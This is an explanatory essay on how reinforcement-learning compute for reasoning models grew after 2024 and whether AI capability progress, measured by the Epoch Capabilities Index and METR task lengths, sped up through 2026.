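Post-training compute has recently grown much faster than training compute did between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The new post-training techniques rely on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts difficult problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and training makes it more likely to repeat the steps that led to correct answers. The resulting reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was the first widely known example.

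Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* collects what outsiders know about the compute involved. Four months after releasing the full version of o1, OpenAI presented o3 with a graph on which it had ten times o1's training compute, a growth rate of a thousandfold a year. The presenters didn't explain the axis, but it almost certainly counts only the reasoning stage. The earliest version of o1 on the graph has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already solves a quarter of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, which a model with so little compute in total could hardly have done.

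RL compute could grow that fast because it started so low. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the RL stage of its R1 model, which scored about as well as o1. That is about twice what OpenAI used for all of GPT-3, but only a fifth of what DeepSeek used for pre-training, and it cost around $1 million. For two other reasoning models, from NVIDIA and Microsoft, the RL stage used less than 1 percent and less than 0.01 percent of the pre-training compute, respectively. Both models also learned from examples written by other reasoning models, so they may not be a good guide to what it takes to build the best model. Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 research and now runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on the RL stage and was working quickly to raise that spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

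The pattern resembles the catch-up growth of language models, which ended around 2020 when their training runs became as large as any in AI. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in RL compute would have to end the same way. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times as much as R1's RL stage, and a developer increasing RL compute tenfold every four months would close that gap in nine months. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as the largest runs do, or about fourfold a year. In September 2025 Epoch AI again predicted that the fast growth would not last much more than another year.

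With GPT-3, OpenAI multiplied its total training compute by about a hundred in 2020. But if RL takes 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, a developer can multiply RL compute by a hundred and only double the total. This second jump is almost invisible on a graph of total training compute, where GPT-3's lead is clear.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare two ways of improving a reasoning model, training it with more reinforcement learning (RL) and letting it write a longer chain of reasoning for each answer, which raises the cost of every use. He found that a gain that takes 100 times as much compute per answer takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Developers could afford increases like that when RL cost $1 million or less, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon, with most further gains coming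 from longer, more expensive answers. His ratio comes from one company's models and benchmark results.

### Faster progress after April 2024

The clearest sign of a change in these years comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. The rate went from about 8 points a year to about 15, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The research organization METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it half the time. Growth in that measure also sped up, by 40 percent in October 2024.

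Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more thoroughly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. Three measures showed strong evidence of faster progress. Two separate straight lines described those three best, with reasoning models starting higher than other models and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, followed a single straight line. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers may not have trained for, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL works best because a computer can check the answers.

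Nobody has yet been able to divide the acceleration between inputs, methods and returns. Within a few months, developers started using more reinforcement learning, had their models write out reasoning, and used more compute on each answer. Epoch AI says these changes coincided so closely that its split between reasoning models and others isn't clean.

The case for a method shift is still fairly strong. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129 in November 2024, and o1 scored 143 a month later. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's improvement to a major new technique rather than to much more training compute. GPT-4.5 scored only 11 points more than GPT-4, despite at least three times the compute and two years of other improvements. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, so the acceleration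 can't have come from a jump in total training compute like the one in 2020.

Part of the gain from o1 to o3, however, must have come from using more compute for RL, since OpenAI's graph shows AIME scores rising steadily as RL compute is multiplied. Reasoning models also use far more compute per answer. This accounts for a large part of their performance, but training compute figures, such as GPT-3's, exclude it. Someone who counts compute per answer as an input will credit less of o1's gain to the new method.

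A change in returns is the hardest of the three to check. Outsiders could compare GPT-3 with a curve published in advance, but in 2025 Epoch AI knew of no rigorous scaling law for reasoning training. The graphs OpenAI and DeepSeek have shown look roughly like familiar scaling curves, with a similar gain each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, which suggests steady returns within the new method. The index doesn't show whether returns changed, because it measures points per year and developers were increasing several kinds of compute at different rates in those years.

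Reasoning models may not explain the whole acceleration either. The first of them appeared five months after the acceleration began, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024. Epoch AI's highest score for a model without reasoning rose from 127.6 that April to 134.3 in October, or about 12 points a year, after rising less than 2 points in the previous thirteen months. The change came partly from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which by Amodei's account cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, about as much as GPT-4. These scores cover only a handful of models, each with an uncertainty of several points, so they are weak evidence that ordinary methods had also begun to improve faster.

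Progress did not slow in 2026, although Epoch AI had forecast that RL compute would be close to its ceiling by then, which might have slowed it. The best score rose about 12 points in the year after o1's full release, then another 7 in the six months to June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that September. Epoch AI finds a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

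Steady progress is consistent with a catch-up. Developers may have taken longer than expected to reach the ceiling, perhaps because suitable problems are hard to write. Or they may have reached it and found gains elsewhere, in better methods, larger base models or longer answers. Epoch AI had allowed for gains of this kind in 2025, when it noted that innovations in data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models up to then. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing how much compute the 2026 models used for RL, and developers were disclosing very little about that even when the amounts were small.
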